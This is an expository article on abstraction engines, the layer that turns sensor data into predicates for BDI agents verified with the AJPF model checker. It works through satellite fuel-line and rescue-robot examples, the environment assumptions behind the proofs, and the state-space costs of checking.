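# Abstraction engines: turning sensor data into predicates for verified agents, and what changes when a language model does it

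## Background: agents that reason with predicates and how they are verified

An abstraction engine is a layer of software inside an autonomous machine such as a satellite, a car or a rescue robot. It turns sensor readings into discrete statements like "the thruster is broken", passes them to a program that decides what to do, and turns the decisions into commands for motors and valves. The computer scientists Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher developed the idea with colleagues from 2010 onwards, alongside a method for proving that the decision-making program meets stated requirements. The proofs take the discrete statements as given, so their value once the machine is running depends heavily on the layer that produces those statements, whether it is a handful of threshold rules or, as in some recent systems, a language model.

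### Why sensors and agents need a layer between them

The lowest layer of such a machine consists of feedback controllers, which measure a quantity, compare it with a target and correct the difference. This works until something changes abruptly. If a fuel line ruptures, the machine has to switch valves to use another line, and adjusting the old controller more finely can't do this. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) argue for a separate decision-making program to handle cases like this in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*.

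That program works with predicates, which are statements that are true or false of named things, such as broken(thruster1), while the controllers work with numbers. In a satellite example from Dennis and Fisher's group, the decision-maker needs "a thruster is broken" but the control system has "thruster fuel pressure is 65.3". Nobody can write a rule for every possible pressure, so someone has to decide which pressures indicate a broken thruster, and software has to apply that decision to the data.

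The other problem is speed. Dennis (2024) reports in *The MCAPL Framework Manual 2024* that agents of this type cannot process perceptions from real or simulated sensors fast enough and get "clogged". This happens because in Gwendolen, the programming language her group uses, each new perception first becomes a task for the agent, which needs two turns of its reasoning cycle to turn the perception into a belief. A sensor that reports a slightly different distance every moment can create these tasks faster than the agent can complete them.

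The abstraction engine deals with both problems by passing on only what the agent needs for its decisions. It may turn a reading of "distance = 5.4m" into "too close", or pass on nothing. It also turns the agent's "slow down" into a deceleration of 1 m/s². Dennis calls this division of labour a rule of thumb and says it takes some experimenting before the reasoning keeps up with the machine. EASS, a variant of Gwendolen, has the abstraction layer built in and also skips the step of turning perceptions into tasks.

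### Beliefs, goals, intentions and plans

The program that makes the decisions is a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent. *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (2020) traces the model to the philosopher Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, which was about how people reason towards action. In software, a belief is an entry in the program's store of statements, and it may be incomplete or wrong. A desire, or goal, is a statement that the agent is supposed to make true. An intention is a goal that the agent is pursuing by some chosen means. The agent chooses the means from a set of plans, which a programmer normally writes in advance, and does not invent new ones.

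The book chapter *Autonomous Systems Architectures* prefers BDI agents to other decision-making software, such as neural networks and ordinary controllers, because the reasons for that software's choices are often opaque, which makes it hard to analyse formally. A BDI agent has its reasons written down. In the chapter's example, a spacecraft has one goal to land soon and another to stay aloft until landing is safe. An engineer can look up which goals the agent held, and what it believed about the terrain, when it started its descent.

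Muller and Dennis (2008), in *Gwendolen*, introduced the language as a test case for a set of verification tools, so its designers had proofs in mind from the start. The following plan comes from a small Gwendolen program in the 2018 paper, for a robot that searches a grid of squares for a person buried in rubble:

```
+!leave : { ~B at(X1,Y1), B unchecked(X,Y) } ← +at(X,Y), move_to(X,Y);
```

The part before the colon is the trigger, which here is the robot acquiring the goal of being able to leave the area. The guard, in braces, gives the conditions under which the plan applies. Here, the robot must not yet believe that it is at any square, and it must believe that some square is unchecked. The body comes after the arrow. In it, the robot records the belief that it is at the unchecked square, then commands its motors to move it there. Capital letters are variables, which the interpreter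 fills in by matching them against the robot's beliefs.

The sign ~B marks the absence of a belief, which is different from believing the opposite. The same program concludes that the whole area is empty once no square is left without a belief that it is empty. A missing predicate can therefore trigger a plan just as a present one can, so the agent may act because the sensor layer reported nothing. "Leave" is what Gwendolen calls an achieve goal. The interpreter keeps trying plans for it until the matching belief appears in the store, then drops the goal whether or not the belief is true.

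*Gwendolen Semantics* (Dennis, 2017) defines the cycle that an agent repeats. The agent selects an intention, collects the plans whose trigger and guard match, applies one of them (by default the first in the programmer's list), carries out the next step, takes in perceptions and handles messages. Nothing in the cycle is random, so a single agent that receives the same perceptions at the same moments will do the same thing every time.

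### Checking the program itself

Testing checks such an agent on only some of its possible inputs. Theorem proving covers all cases but usually needs an expert and a lot of time. In *Model checking agent programming languages*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2011) chose model checking, which is exhaustive and automatic. A model checker takes a finite description of a system and a required property, and searches every possible execution for one that violates the property. If it finds one, it shows that execution to the engineer. If the search finishes without finding one, the property holds for the system as described.

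Ordinary model checking works on a model that somebody has made of the program, and that model may differ from the program. The first substantial work on BDI agents had this problem. According to *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024), that work translated programs from the agent language AgentSpeak into the input language of SPIN, an existing model checker. Each further agent language would have needed its own translation.

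Java PathFinder, a tool from NASA, needs no separate model. It is a modified Java virtual machine, the software that runs Java programs. Wherever an execution could continue in more than one way, it follows one branch to the end, backtracks, and takes the next, until none is left. Exploring the program's real executions this way is usually much slower than checking a model.

The MCAPL framework builds on that. It combines a toolkit for writing interpreters for BDI languages in Java, which was used to build the Gwendolen interpreter, with AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder), a version of the NASA tool that can inspect the beliefs, goals and intentions the interpreter stores. A Gwendolen program runs inside an interpreter that itself runs inside the checker, so the checker can examine what the agent believes at each state. *Model Checking of vGOAL* raises the question of whether the interpreters render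 the languages faithfully. This is a fair concern about what a program means, but it matters less for the proof if the deployed agent runs on the same interpreter, because any quirk would then be present during both verification and deployment.

The system is relatively slow, according to the 2011 paper. In the teaching examples in Dennis's manual, one check on a program with two rescue agents takes 14 seconds and visits 2,055 distinct states, and building a model of 3,546 states for another program takes several minutes. The check happens before the agent runs, so it doesn't slow the agent in operation. Engineers still choose the tool for new designs. *Safe-ROS* (2025) uses AJPF to check a BDI agent that serves as a robot's safety function, and *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends BDI agents partly because AJPF checks the same code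 that will run in operation.

Requirements for AJPF are formulas in a small property language. It adds a handful of operators about agents to a standard logic of time.

| Operator | Holds when |
|---|---|
| **B** f | f follows from the agent's beliefs |
| **G** f | f is among the agent's goals |
| **I** f | f is a goal and the agent has selected a plan for it |
| **A** f | the last action that changed the environment was f, and this agent took it |
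| **P** f | f is a percept that holds in the agent's environment, for instance a simulation |
| □ φ | φ is true now and at every later moment |
| ◇ φ | φ is true now or at some later moment |

An example from the 2018 paper, again about rescue, is

**B** found_human ⇒ ◇(**B** is_free ∨ **I** make_free)

The formula means that if the robot believes it has found a trapped person, then eventually it either believes the person is free or intends to free them. A robot that forms the intention and then fails at every attempt still satisfies the formula, because the formula doesn't require that anyone gets out.

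### From facts to beliefs

That last feature is deliberate and central to the approach. The usual safety requirement for a machine is □¬bad, which means that nothing bad ever happens. In the 2018 paper, Dennis and colleagues replace it with □**B**¬bad, which they explain as the agent never believing that something bad happens. The other common kind of requirement, that something good eventually happens, likewise changes from ◇good to ◇**B** good. The engineer then proves that the agent never deliberately makes a choice that it believes to be unsafe.

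The formula and its explanation do not quite match. Strictly, □**B**¬bad requires the agent to believe at every moment that nothing bad is happening. □¬**B** bad requires only that the agent never believe something bad is happening, so it is weaker, and an agent with no belief either way satisfies it. AJPF works with the weaker version. Its property language allows only simple positive statements inside **B**, and the worked example in Dennis's manual is □¬**B** bad for a medic robot. The difference matters for an agent that gets its predicates from a separate layer. If the layer fails to report a danger, the agent does not come to believe in it, and □¬**B** bad can stay true while the danger is real.

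One reason to limit verification to the agent's beliefs and choices is that in many of these machines the agent replaces a human pilot or operator, while engineers already trust the control system underneath. The open question is then whether the agent would decide as a competent person would, given the same information. *Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) presents verified choices of this kind as evidence towards certification.

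The other motive is that hybrid automata, the established alternative, handle complicated decisions poorly. A hybrid automaton describes a machine and its surroundings together as a set of modes. Each mode has equations for how the continuous quantities change and a condition that must stay true while the mode lasts. Further conditions fix the values with which the next mode begins. One of the simplest examples is a heating system with an "on" mode, in which the temperature rises, and an "off" mode, in which it falls. To check a hybrid automaton, a tool calculates all the values the quantities can reach within a mode, then uses the values at the exit as the starting region for the next mode, and so on.

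This chain makes it hard to check the decision-making alone, because the region for any mode depends on the modes before it. The tools also restrict what an engineer can write. Linear hybrid automata, the most widely used class, allow only conditions that join linear inequalities with "and". The engineer has to model a decision containing "or" as a series of extra transitions, though it is intuitively one step, and the checker may then split each resulting state into several regions. Dennis and colleagues say this scales poorly, relying on earlier comparisons. They add that modellers commonly avoid the problem by replacing the whole decision process with an arbitrary choice among its possible outcomes. The checker then reports problems in situations that the real agent would have ruled out. The engineer has also verified a model of the implemented system rather than the program itself.

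Other tools ease some of this. PHAVer lets an engineer check one part of a system against a simplified model of the rest, much like the approach of Dennis and Fisher's group, though it still handles only linear hybrid automata. KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, can establish stronger and more general results, but it takes skilled labour and uses a low-level language in which complex decisions are cumbersome to express. Dennis and colleagues describe their method as complementary to this tradition. Hybrid automata represent the physics well but tend to simplify away the decisions, while checking the agent alone has the opposite strength and weakness.

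A more general complaint is that nobody can model the real world exhaustively. A coarse model may be far from reality, and a detailed one is often too hard to analyse. Either way, the modeller builds assumptions into an executable model, where the people who rely on the result may never see them. Dennis and colleagues prefer to let the agent receive any combination of perceptions during the check, which assumes almost nothing about the world, and to state any further assumptions they need as separate formulas.

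### Getting back to facts

They acknowledge that their guarantees are "about the autonomous system's decisions, not about its external effects". Predicting what will happen in the rubble therefore also requires an account of how the robot's decisions lead to those effects. The search robot example shows how to provide one.

AJPF established that if the robot never believes that it sees a person, then it eventually believes that it has been at every square of the grid. (The property language has no "every", so on a grid of three by three the formula lists all nine squares.) This is a result about beliefs only. Dennis and colleagues then add three environment assumptions, which are explicit hypotheses about the sensors, the motors and the world:

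- the robot believes that it sees a person if and only if it is in the same square as the person;
- the robot believes that it is at a square if and only if it is there;
- the person stays in one square.

Together, these imply that the robot finds the person. If it never believed that it saw anyone, then by the AJPF result it would eventually believe that it was at the person's square. By the movement assumption it would really be there, and by the sensor assumption it would then believe that it saw the person, which is a contradiction. So at some point the robot believes that it sees someone, and by the sensor assumption it is right. An automatic theorem prover confirmed the deduction for the small grid.

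The theorem depends heavily on these assumptions. The one about movement matters because, in the plan quoted earlier, the robot records the belief that it is at the new square before it calls the motors. Only this assumption ties that belief to the robot's actual position. The assumption about the sensors rules out both missed people and false sightings, and it has to hold at every moment. If a detector misses one person in a hundred, the assumption is false and the theorem no longer applies, so it does not give even a 99 per cent guarantee.

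If the person moves, the deduction fails too, since robot and person may keep missing each other. Dennis's manual shows one way to weaken such an assumption and still get a result. AJPF can export the executions it has explored to Prism, a probabilistic model checker. In the manual's version of the search, the person moves among three squares, with a 50 per cent chance of being in the middle one and 30 and 20 per cent for the others, and the robot starts its round again whenever it has found nobody. From these probabilities, which someone had to supply, Prism calculates a probability of 1 that the robot eventually believes it has found the person, even though an endless run of misses remains possible.

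## A geostationary satellite: the abstraction engine is defined (2010)

A satellite in geostationary orbit circles the Earth above the equator in the time the planet takes to turn once, so it appears fixed in the sky from the ground. Sunlight, the gravity of the Sun and Moon, and the Earth's uneven shape constantly push it away from its assigned position, and a feedback controller corrects these small errors. If a fuel line ruptures, the escaping fuel can quickly push the satellite out of position while the thruster that should bring it back loses pressure. The satellite then needs new valve settings, possibly another thruster, and a path back.

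Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2010) defined the abstraction engine around this case in *Declarative Abstractions for Agent Based Hybrid Control Systems*, which they presented at a workshop in Toronto. The paper describes the parts of the system, gives formal rules for how they interact, and reports a prototype that controls a simulated satellite. The team believed it was the first to connect agents and control systems through a formal semantics.

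### Four engines and four sets of data

The design has four components, which the paper calls engines:

- The physical engine (Π) is the conventional control system. It reads the sensors, runs the feedback controller and operates the valves and thrusters.
- The continuous engine (Ω) does numerical work on request, such as computing a path back to the assigned position.
- The abstraction engine (A) passes information between the numerical parts and the agent, translating it in both directions.
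- The reasoning engine (R) is the BDI agent.

The reasoning engine has no direct connection to the physical or continuous engine, so it must go through the abstraction engine to have a valve moved or a path computed.

Lincoln, Veres and colleagues, in *An Agent Based Framework for Adaptive Control and Decision Making*, prefer to have a continuous engine simulate the near future when needed, arguing that a table of responses prepared in advance would get too big. Their example is a robot that picks its next manoeuvre from its own motion, a map of what lies ahead, the wear on its motors and any outside disturbance. With only ten cases for each, the table would have 10,000 entries. In their satellite simulation, a thruster gradually lost power, and the continuous engine tested whether the current plan would still bring the satellite to its target, returning 1 for yes and 0 for no. When the thruster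 fell below 98 per cent of its proper strength, the planned thrusts missed the target.

So a predicate can also express a prediction, and then its truth depends on the simulator as well as the sensors. The continuous engine in that test used simplified orbital equations and left out the disturbances that the simulated world applied to the satellite.

The engines exchange information through four sets:

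| Set | Contents | Who adds to it | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δ | incoming data about the machine and its surroundings | physical engine | abstraction engine |
| Σ | shared beliefs | abstraction and reasoning engines | both |
| Γ | actions that the agent wants | reasoning engine | abstraction engine |
| Q | calculations that the agent wants | reasoning engine | abstraction engine |

The shared beliefs in Σ are ground atomic formulae, meaning single predicates with every variable filled in, such as broken(x) for the x thruster. They can't contain "and", "or" or "not", so the abstraction engine can't post "the x thruster is not broken". It can only remove broken(x) or use another predicate that means the thruster works. The engine therefore has to remove shared beliefs as well as add them.

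### Putting data into logical form

In the prototype, the physical engine sends sensor data as a text label followed by numbers, such as "xthruster1" followed by the current, voltage and fuel pressure of the first thruster in the x direction. A function called fof (for "first-order form") turns this into the predicate thruster(x,1,C,V,P), where C, V and P stand for the three numbers. *Agent-based Autonomous Systems and Abstraction Engines* (Dennis, Aitken and colleagues, 2016) gives a simpler example, in which a distance reading becomes distance(2.5). In both cases fof changes only the format, and the system must still determine whether 2.5 is too close or whether the thruster works.

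The change of format is still useful because it separates the direction and the thruster's number from the label, so one rule about thruster(X,N,C,V,P) can cover every thruster on the satellite. In *Reducing Code Complexity in Hybrid Control Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues measured the benefit by adding spare thrusters to the simulation. Each new thruster needed seven more lines in the abstraction engine, to convert its label, and no change to the reasoning engine. They also wrote the controller as a finite state machine, a program that lists the possible situations and the transitions between them, and found that it grew faster than linearly. A revised version of the paper, *Reducing Code Complexity in Hybrid Autonomous Control Systems*, calls the growth exponential. The comparison only covers two to five thrusters, and it measures the agent version in lines of code but the state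 machine in states and entries. It is decent evidence that the agent version grows more slowly, but I would not read much into the exact rates.

Once the data is in logical form, the layer has two functions. Abstraction, written abs, takes the data from Δ to the shared beliefs in Σ. Reification, written rei, turns requests from Γ and Q into instructions for the physical engine or calculations for the continuous engine. A second conversion, fof⁻¹, puts these into the format the numerical software uses. For example, set_valves(x,1) becomes set_x1_valves.

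### The rules of exchange

The paper represents the whole system as a tuple ⟨Π, Ω, A, R, Δ, Σ, Γ, Q⟩ and gives sixteen rules for how it can change. In each rule, the part above the line is a condition and the part below is the resulting change to the system. Dots stand for whatever stays the same. Taking in sensor data works like this:

```
Ar —per(fof(Δ))→ Ar′
─────────────────────────────────────────────────────────
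⟨…, (L, Ar), R, Δ, …⟩  →  ⟨…, (fof(Δ) : L, Ar′), R, ∅, …⟩
```

Here the abstraction engine consists of a log L of past data and everything else, Ar. If it can perceive the converted data, it adds that data to the front of the log, and Δ becomes empty. (The prototype keeps only the latest data and has no log.)

Reading Σ has no such effect. Both engines can perceive the shared beliefs as often as they like, and the beliefs remain until one of the engines removes them. The rule for removal by the abstraction engine is:

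```
A —(−Σ b)→ A′
───────────────────────────────────────────
⟨…, A, R, Σ, …⟩  →  ⟨…, A′, R, Σ \ {b}, …⟩
```

If the abstraction engine takes the step "remove b", then b is removed from Σ. A matching rule adds b, and the reasoning engine can also add and remove shared beliefs. These beliefs don't expire, so an outdated one stays in Σ until some code removes it.

Actions go in the other direction. The reasoning engine places an action γ in Γ, and this rule then applies:

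```
γ ∈ Γ      ⟨Π, Ω, A, …⟩ —rei(γ)→ ⟨Π′, Ω, A′, …⟩
───────────────────────────────────────────────────
⟨Π, Ω, A, …, Γ, Q⟩  →  ⟨Π′, Ω, A′, …, Γ \ {γ}, Q⟩
```

The abstraction engine translates γ, the physical engine changes accordingly, and γ leaves the set of outstanding requests. The translation may involve several commands, but the rule treats them as one step.

None of these rules requires a shared belief to be true, or even to follow from the data. An abstraction engine that posted broken(x) at random would satisfy them. The formal definition specifies where the layer sits in the system but not how it reaches its judgements, because the definition was meant to assume as little as possible about the inside of each engine. Threshold rules are one way to reach them. *Satellite Control Using Rational Agent Programming*, a 2010 magazine article by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, notes that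 neural and fuzzy methods can also help to turn sensor data into logical statements, though it considers them less suitable for stating goals and rules of behaviour.

### A ruptured fuel line, step by step

The simulated satellite has thrusters in three directions, x, y and z. Each has two fuel lines, and there are spare thrusters in case both lines fail. Two plans in the abstraction engine decide whether a thruster is broken:

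```
+thruster(X,N,C,V,P) :
  { ~B broken(X), B thruster_bank_line(X,N,L), P < 1 } ← +Σ broken(X);

+thruster(X,N,C,V,P) :
  { B broken(X), B thruster_bank_line(X,N,L), 1 < P } ← −Σ broken(X);
```

The published code has P1 instead of P in the guards, evidently by mistake. The belief thruster_bank_line(X,N,L) records that direction X currently uses thruster N and fuel line L. Checking this belief prevents an idle spare with no fuel pressure from being counted as broken. The first plan adds the shared belief when the pressure drops below 1, and the second removes it when the pressure is above 1. At exactly 1, neither plan applies, so the shared belief doesn't change. The paper doesn't give a unit for this threshold or a reason for choosing it.

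Suppose direction x uses thruster 1 and fuel line 1. The readings that follow are invented.

1. The physical engine sends a current of 0.8, a voltage of 12 and a pressure of 2.4. After fof this is thruster(x,1,0.8,12,2.4). Neither plan applies, so nothing reaches the reasoning engine. The same goes for every similar reading, however many arrive.
2. The fuel line bursts, and the next reading is thruster(x,1,0.8,12,0.6). The first plan applies, and the abstraction engine adds broken(x) to Σ.
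3. The reasoning engine perceives Σ and acquires the belief broken(x). It has one plan for a broken thruster on its first fuel line and another for one on its second. The first-line plan matches, and the agent puts change_fuel_line(x,1) in Γ.
4. The abstraction engine picks up the request as a goal and runs set_valves(x,1,off,off,on,on). It then replaces thruster_bank_line(x,1,1) with thruster_bank_line(x,1,2) in Σ and removes broken(x).
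5. The next pressure reading is 2.3. Neither plan applies, and the satellite carries on with its second fuel line.

If the pressure in step 5 were still 0.4, the layer would post broken(x) again. The agent would then find the thruster on its second line and request change_bank, a switch to the next thruster. The layer would turn that request into three commands: select thruster 2, turn thruster 1 off, and turn thruster 2 on. The agent's program contains no valve settings or pressures. Neither the agent's program nor the layer's code checks that another thruster exists, and the layer simply adds one to the current thruster's number.

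Removing broken(x) in step 4 lets the agent respond if the second line later ruptures. The agent reacts when it acquires the belief, and the layer adds the belief only if it isn't already there. If broken(x) stayed in Σ after the repair, that rupture would produce no new belief, and the agent would do nothing.

But the layer removes broken(x) because it has sent the valve commands, before it has measured whether they worked. The authors added another plan as a safeguard. When broken(x) disappears, the layer checks its stored pressure reading and puts broken(x) back if the reading is below 1.

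This creates a timing problem that the paper doesn't discuss. If no new data has arrived since the valves moved, the stored reading is still the 0.6 from the burst line. The layer would then post broken(x) for a thruster that may be working again. Because the thruster is already on its second line, the agent would give up on it and switch to a spare. The problem doesn't appear in the formal rule, which treats the valve change as a single, instantaneous step.

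A later version of the code, in an appendix to Dennis and colleagues' *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, handles this better. After setting the valves, it deletes the stored reading, waits for the change to take effect, and only then removes broken(x). If the pressure is still low, the next thruster data restores the belief. Because of the wait, Σ still contains broken(x) for a while after a successful repair, but the agent no longer acts on a reading from before the repair.

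Neither version handles missing data. If a sensor stops reporting, no new thruster(x,…) arrives and Σ doesn't change, so the agent keeps treating a thruster as fine if it was fine when its sensor failed.

### Finding out whether the satellite is in position

The thruster plans compare one number with a threshold, but checking the satellite's position requires all six numbers that the physical engine sends as location(L1,…,L6). The layer has the continuous engine run comp_distance, a MatLab function that takes the six numbers and returns "in" or "out", depending on whether the satellite is close enough to where it should be.

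The formal rules split the calculation into a request and a later answer, so that the layer can handle other data while it waits. In the code, the plan for location data suspends itself until the result arrives, deletes the result so that the plan will also wait for the next one, and records bound_info(in) or bound_info(out) as a private belief of the layer. Two other plans compare this belief with the contents of Σ. If Σ contains proximity_to_centre(in) and the new answer is "out", the layer replaces the old belief with proximity_to_centre(out). If the answer is the same, the layer leaves Σ unchanged.

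Position therefore has a predicate for each outcome, while a working thruster is represented only by the absence of broken(x). This makes the agent's position beliefs easier to inspect, because Σ always contains one of the two position predicates. Those beliefs can still be out of date, because the last "in" or "out" remains if location data stops arriving.

When the agent learns that the satellite is out of position, it adopts the goal of returning and puts plan_approach_to_centre(P) in Q, with P as a blank for the answer. The layer adds the current six numbers and passes the query to the continuous engine, which computes a path. What comes back is only a name for the resulting plan. The agent asks for the plan with that name to be executed, then removes the answer from Σ itself. (In the formal rules, the answer comes back through Q. The prototype posts it as a shared belief instead.)

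*Agent Based Approaches to Engineering Autonomous Space Software* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, March 2010) describes an earlier prototype in which the layer posted the six position numbers in Σ whenever the satellite strayed, and the reasoning engine passed them on when it requested a path. By May, the layer kept the numbers internal. This simplified the agent's program and removed six real numbers, with their practically unlimited combinations, from the information the agent could receive.

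The published listings also contain two small mismatches between the engines. The layer posts its answer under the name plan_approach_to_**center**, while the agent waits for plan_approach_to_**centre**. If the code were run exactly as printed, the agent would wait forever. To switch thrusters, the agent sends change_bank with two arguments, but the layer's plan accepts only one. The program that ran in the simulation presumably had neither error. Each engine's code looks fine on its own, so someone who checked only the reasoning engine, and supplied the answers it was waiting for, would miss both.

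The simulation worked, according to the magazine article. The satellite started some distance from its assigned position and suffered failures ranging from short circuits to burst fuel lines. It returned to its position and stayed there while the agent dealt with the faults. The article doesn't give the number of runs or the success rate, so the result shows that the design can work but gives little evidence of how reliably it does.

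### Two functions that were hard to find in the code

The word "declarative" in the paper's title describes a goal that Dennis and colleagues had not yet achieved. A declarative program states what holds under which conditions and leaves the order of operations to the software that runs it. They wanted the abstraction engine's code to show directly which data led to which predicate, and which valves a decision to change fuel lines would operate.

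Their Gwendolen code did not allow this. They say that abstraction and reification are "not so easy to 'read off'" and that housekeeping partly hides them. The thruster plans are fairly clear, since each pairs a pressure condition with broken(X). For position, a reader has to follow the data through a calculation, a wait, a deletion and a private belief before reaching the shared belief. Even then, the code doesn't give the distance at which "in" becomes "out", which is inside the MatLab function. For reification, the commands that switch thrusters are mixed with lines that update the shared beliefs.

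The code also doesn't quite fit the formal definition, in which abs is a function from Δ to Σ. In the program, whether a low pressure leads to broken(x) depends on which thruster the layer has recorded as in use and whether it has already posted the predicate, so one can't work out the shared beliefs from the latest data alone.

As a remedy, the authors proposed treating abstraction as a query on a data stream. A database query runs once on stored records, while a stream query runs continuously and updates its answer as data arrives. An engineer might define broken(X) as "the thruster in use for X has a pressure below 1". The software would add the predicate when the condition became true and remove it when it became false, so the programmer would not have to write the removal separately. The authors hoped this would also avoid storing long logs. They thought something similar might work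 for reification, but called that more speculative.

The researchers had begun to doubt that a BDI language was right for the abstraction engine. The companion paper on code size points out that abstraction is not mainly about making decisions, which is what BDI languages are for, and considers statements in temporal logic as an alternative. Another motive was that, if abs and rei were explicit, software might use them to generate the simplified models of the physical and continuous engines needed for model checking.

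In the later satellite code, the abstraction engine was still a Gwendolen program rather than one written in the custom language, and stream processing was still under investigation. The 2016 paper instead simplified the architecture by dropping the continuous engine, the query set Q and the requirement to put data into logical form first.

The Gwendolen code still provided some of what the authors wanted. It is hard to work out from the code exactly when a predicate will appear, but easy to list the predicates that can appear, by searching for every +Σ and −Σ. Dennis and Fisher's group relied on such a list when they verified the agent.

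## Satellites in low Earth orbit: the layer tells the model checker what to try

A satellite in low Earth orbit flies at an altitude of about 250 to 2,000 km and circles the planet in roughly 90 minutes. It is in range of a ground station for only 5 to 15 minutes per pass, so it has to deal with many faults before anyone on the ground can help. Dennis and colleagues built agents for small formations of these satellites, using the same four engines as in the geostationary design. Each satellite has to reach an assigned position, such as the middle of a line, and stay there. If one fuel line breaks, it has to switch to the other.

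The team had not designed this software with verification in mind. They tested it in simulation and on a hardware rig before model checking the reasoning engine. For the model checking, they needed to know what the agent could perceive, which they worked out by reading the abstraction engine's code.

### Listing the possible beliefs

A satellite's reasoning engine receives information only through the shared beliefs in Σ and through messages from other agents. Dennis and colleagues searched the abstraction engine for every line that adds or removes a shared belief, and found four kinds:

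- close_to(Pos): the satellite is close to position Pos;
- broken(X): thruster X is broken;
- thruster_bank_line(X,B,L): thruster X is using bank B and fuel line L;
- get_close_to(Pos,P): P is a plan for reaching position Pos.

The code gives the predicates but not all the values their arguments can take. The rest came from the satellite and its task. The thrusters are x, y and z, banks and lines are numbered 1 or 2, and there are eight positions, including "none" for a satellite that isn't needed in the formation. The plan P was harder to handle because it stands for a name that the continuous engine generates during operation, so the verifiers used a single stand-in called "plan".

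Pressures and distances don't appear in this list. An engineer could raise the pressure below which a thruster counts as broken without changing the list or any proof based on it, so a proof would still apply if the threshold were badly chosen. It would not cover a layer that posted a fifth kind of predicate. The team compiled the list by hand and wanted to automate this step so that nobody would overlook an input. If they had missed one, the checker would never have supplied it, and any plan it triggers would have gone unchecked.

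### A stand-in for the rest of the satellite

During the check, a small Java program replaces the abstraction engine, the two numerical engines and the satellite. This verification environment only adds and removes shared beliefs and messages, picking a new set of them at random each time the agent acts. An ordinary run would follow one random sequence of events, but AJPF branches at every random choice and explores all the outcomes. After a request to change the fuel line, for example, it explores cases where the thruster works again, where it is still broken, and where another thruster has failed as well.

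The environment does not link actions to their usual effects. For example, it can put the satellite in the middle of the line before the satellite has moved. Leaving out these links lets Dennis and colleagues avoid modelling orbits, fuel and valves.

The robot that searches a grid for a buried person needs the simplest environment of this kind, which varies only whether the robot believes it sees a person. That belief comes only from the sensors, so without the environment AJPF could have explored only searches in which the robot sees nobody. With it, the team proved that whenever the robot believes it can leave, it also believes either that it has found the person or that the area is empty.

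To limit the search, the team treated reasoning as instantaneous and assumed that only actions take time. The shared beliefs can therefore change only when the agent acts. On a real spacecraft, they can change at other times too. *Actions with Durations and Failures in BDI Languages*, by Dennis and Fisher, describes an agent that explores a simulated asteroid field. Its action for following a path only starts the manoeuvre, and the agent then waits until the spacecraft arrives. Its beliefs keep changing while it waits, and other plans deal with any thruster that fails on the way.

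In the verification environment, a fault during a manoeuvre arrives only with the new beliefs that follow an action, so the check leaves out changes that come between two actions. When a thruster failure makes the satellite agent give up, the agent records the abort, drops its goal, informs the leader of the formation and shuts down the thrusters. In flight, a second thruster could fail after the agent has recorded the abort but before it has dropped the goal. Neither step is an action on the environment, so AJPF never checks that order of events. The proof that the agent behaves well "no matter what" it perceives therefore covers only changes that arrive with the beliefs following an action.

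Even so, the check found problems that testing had missed. In simulation, the team had used a "gremlin" agent to break hardware at chosen points, and on the rig they had pushed satellites off course by hand. AJPF could report a fault after any action, and this produced rapid changes for which the agent had no suitable plan. The team added these two plans, among others:

```
+broken(X) : { B aborted(thruster_failure) } ← -fixed(X);

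+broken(X) : { B repairable(X,Y), B fixed(X), ~B aborted(thruster_failure) } ←
    -fixed(X), +!abort(thruster_failure) [perform];
```

One plan is for an agent that has already given up when it learns of a newly broken thruster. The agent only deletes any record that this thruster has been fixed. The other plan makes the agent abort the manoeuvre if a thruster breaks again after a successful repair. ("Perform" marks a goal that ends once its plan has run.) I find this the paper's most convincing evidence for the method, because the code was already working software and an operator might really meet these faults.

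### What the team proved, and what it cost

An agent that may never receive a plan cannot promise to reach its position. Dennis and colleagues therefore put environment assumptions into the properties themselves. Two of them are:

PlanningSucceeds: □(**A** query(get_close_to(middle,P)) ⇒ ◇**B** have_plan(middle,plan))

PlanExecutionSucceeds: □(**A** perf(execute(plan)) ⇒ ◇**B** in_position(middle))

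In words, whenever the agent asks for a plan it eventually believes that it has one, and whenever it has a plan executed it eventually believes that it is in position. Property (15) in the paper's numbering combines them:

PlanningSucceeds ∧ PlanExecutionSucceeds ⇒ ◇**B** maintaining(middle)

Under both assumptions, the agent eventually believes that it is holding its place in the middle of the line. Without the assumption about planning, the team proved only that the agent either comes to believe this or never believes that it has a plan.

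Property (15) leaves out thruster failures. Property (18) allows all three thrusters to fail, and requires the agent to come to believe either that it is holding its place or that a thruster is broken. This is a modest result, since a single reported fault satisfies it, whatever the agent does next.

Property (21) is about recovery. Its conclusion is again that the agent will believe it is holding its place, but now a thruster may break, so the property needs two more assumptions. ChangingLineSucceeds means that after the agent changes a thruster's fuel line, it eventually stops believing that the thruster is broken. NoIrreparableBreaks means that a broken thruster never leads the agent to abort.

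| Property | Beliefs the environment could supply | Possible sets at each step | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (15) | close_to and get_close_to for the middle position | 4 | 33 | 10 s |
| (18) | the same two, plus broken and thruster_bank_line for x, y and z | 256 | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| (21) | the same two, plus broken and thruster_bank_line for x only | 16 | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |

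The third column follows from simple arithmetic. If n beliefs can each be present or absent independently, there are 2ⁿ possible sets, so two beliefs give 4 and eight give 256. The environment chooses a set again after every action, so k actions allow 2ⁿᵏ possible sequences. With eight beliefs, three actions allow nearly 17 million. AJPF explores only 16,609 states because many sequences lead to the same situation, which it doesn't explore twice.

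Listing every possible set of shared beliefs would be infeasible, because there are about 2.1 billion at each step. With every value filled in, the four predicates give 31 separate statements: eight for close_to, three for broken, twelve for thruster_bank_line and eight for get_close_to.

A longer formula can also produce more states from the same program, because each state in the table combines the program's situation with the progress of the check through the formula. Property (21) allows one sixteenth as many input sets as (18) but still needs about a sixth as many states, probably partly because of its two extra assumptions. To cover y and z, the team would have had to add both assumptions for each. They report that this made the automaton too large to build in reasonable time, so they checked (21) with broken(x) as the only possible fault.

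Times don't follow the number of states closely either, because some states require much more logical deduction by the agent than others. All the figures come from a dual-core MacBook with 8 GB of memory, and Dennis and colleagues published the journal version in 2014, so the absolute times would be shorter now. Faster hardware doesn't help much, though, because each additional independent belief doubles the number of sets.

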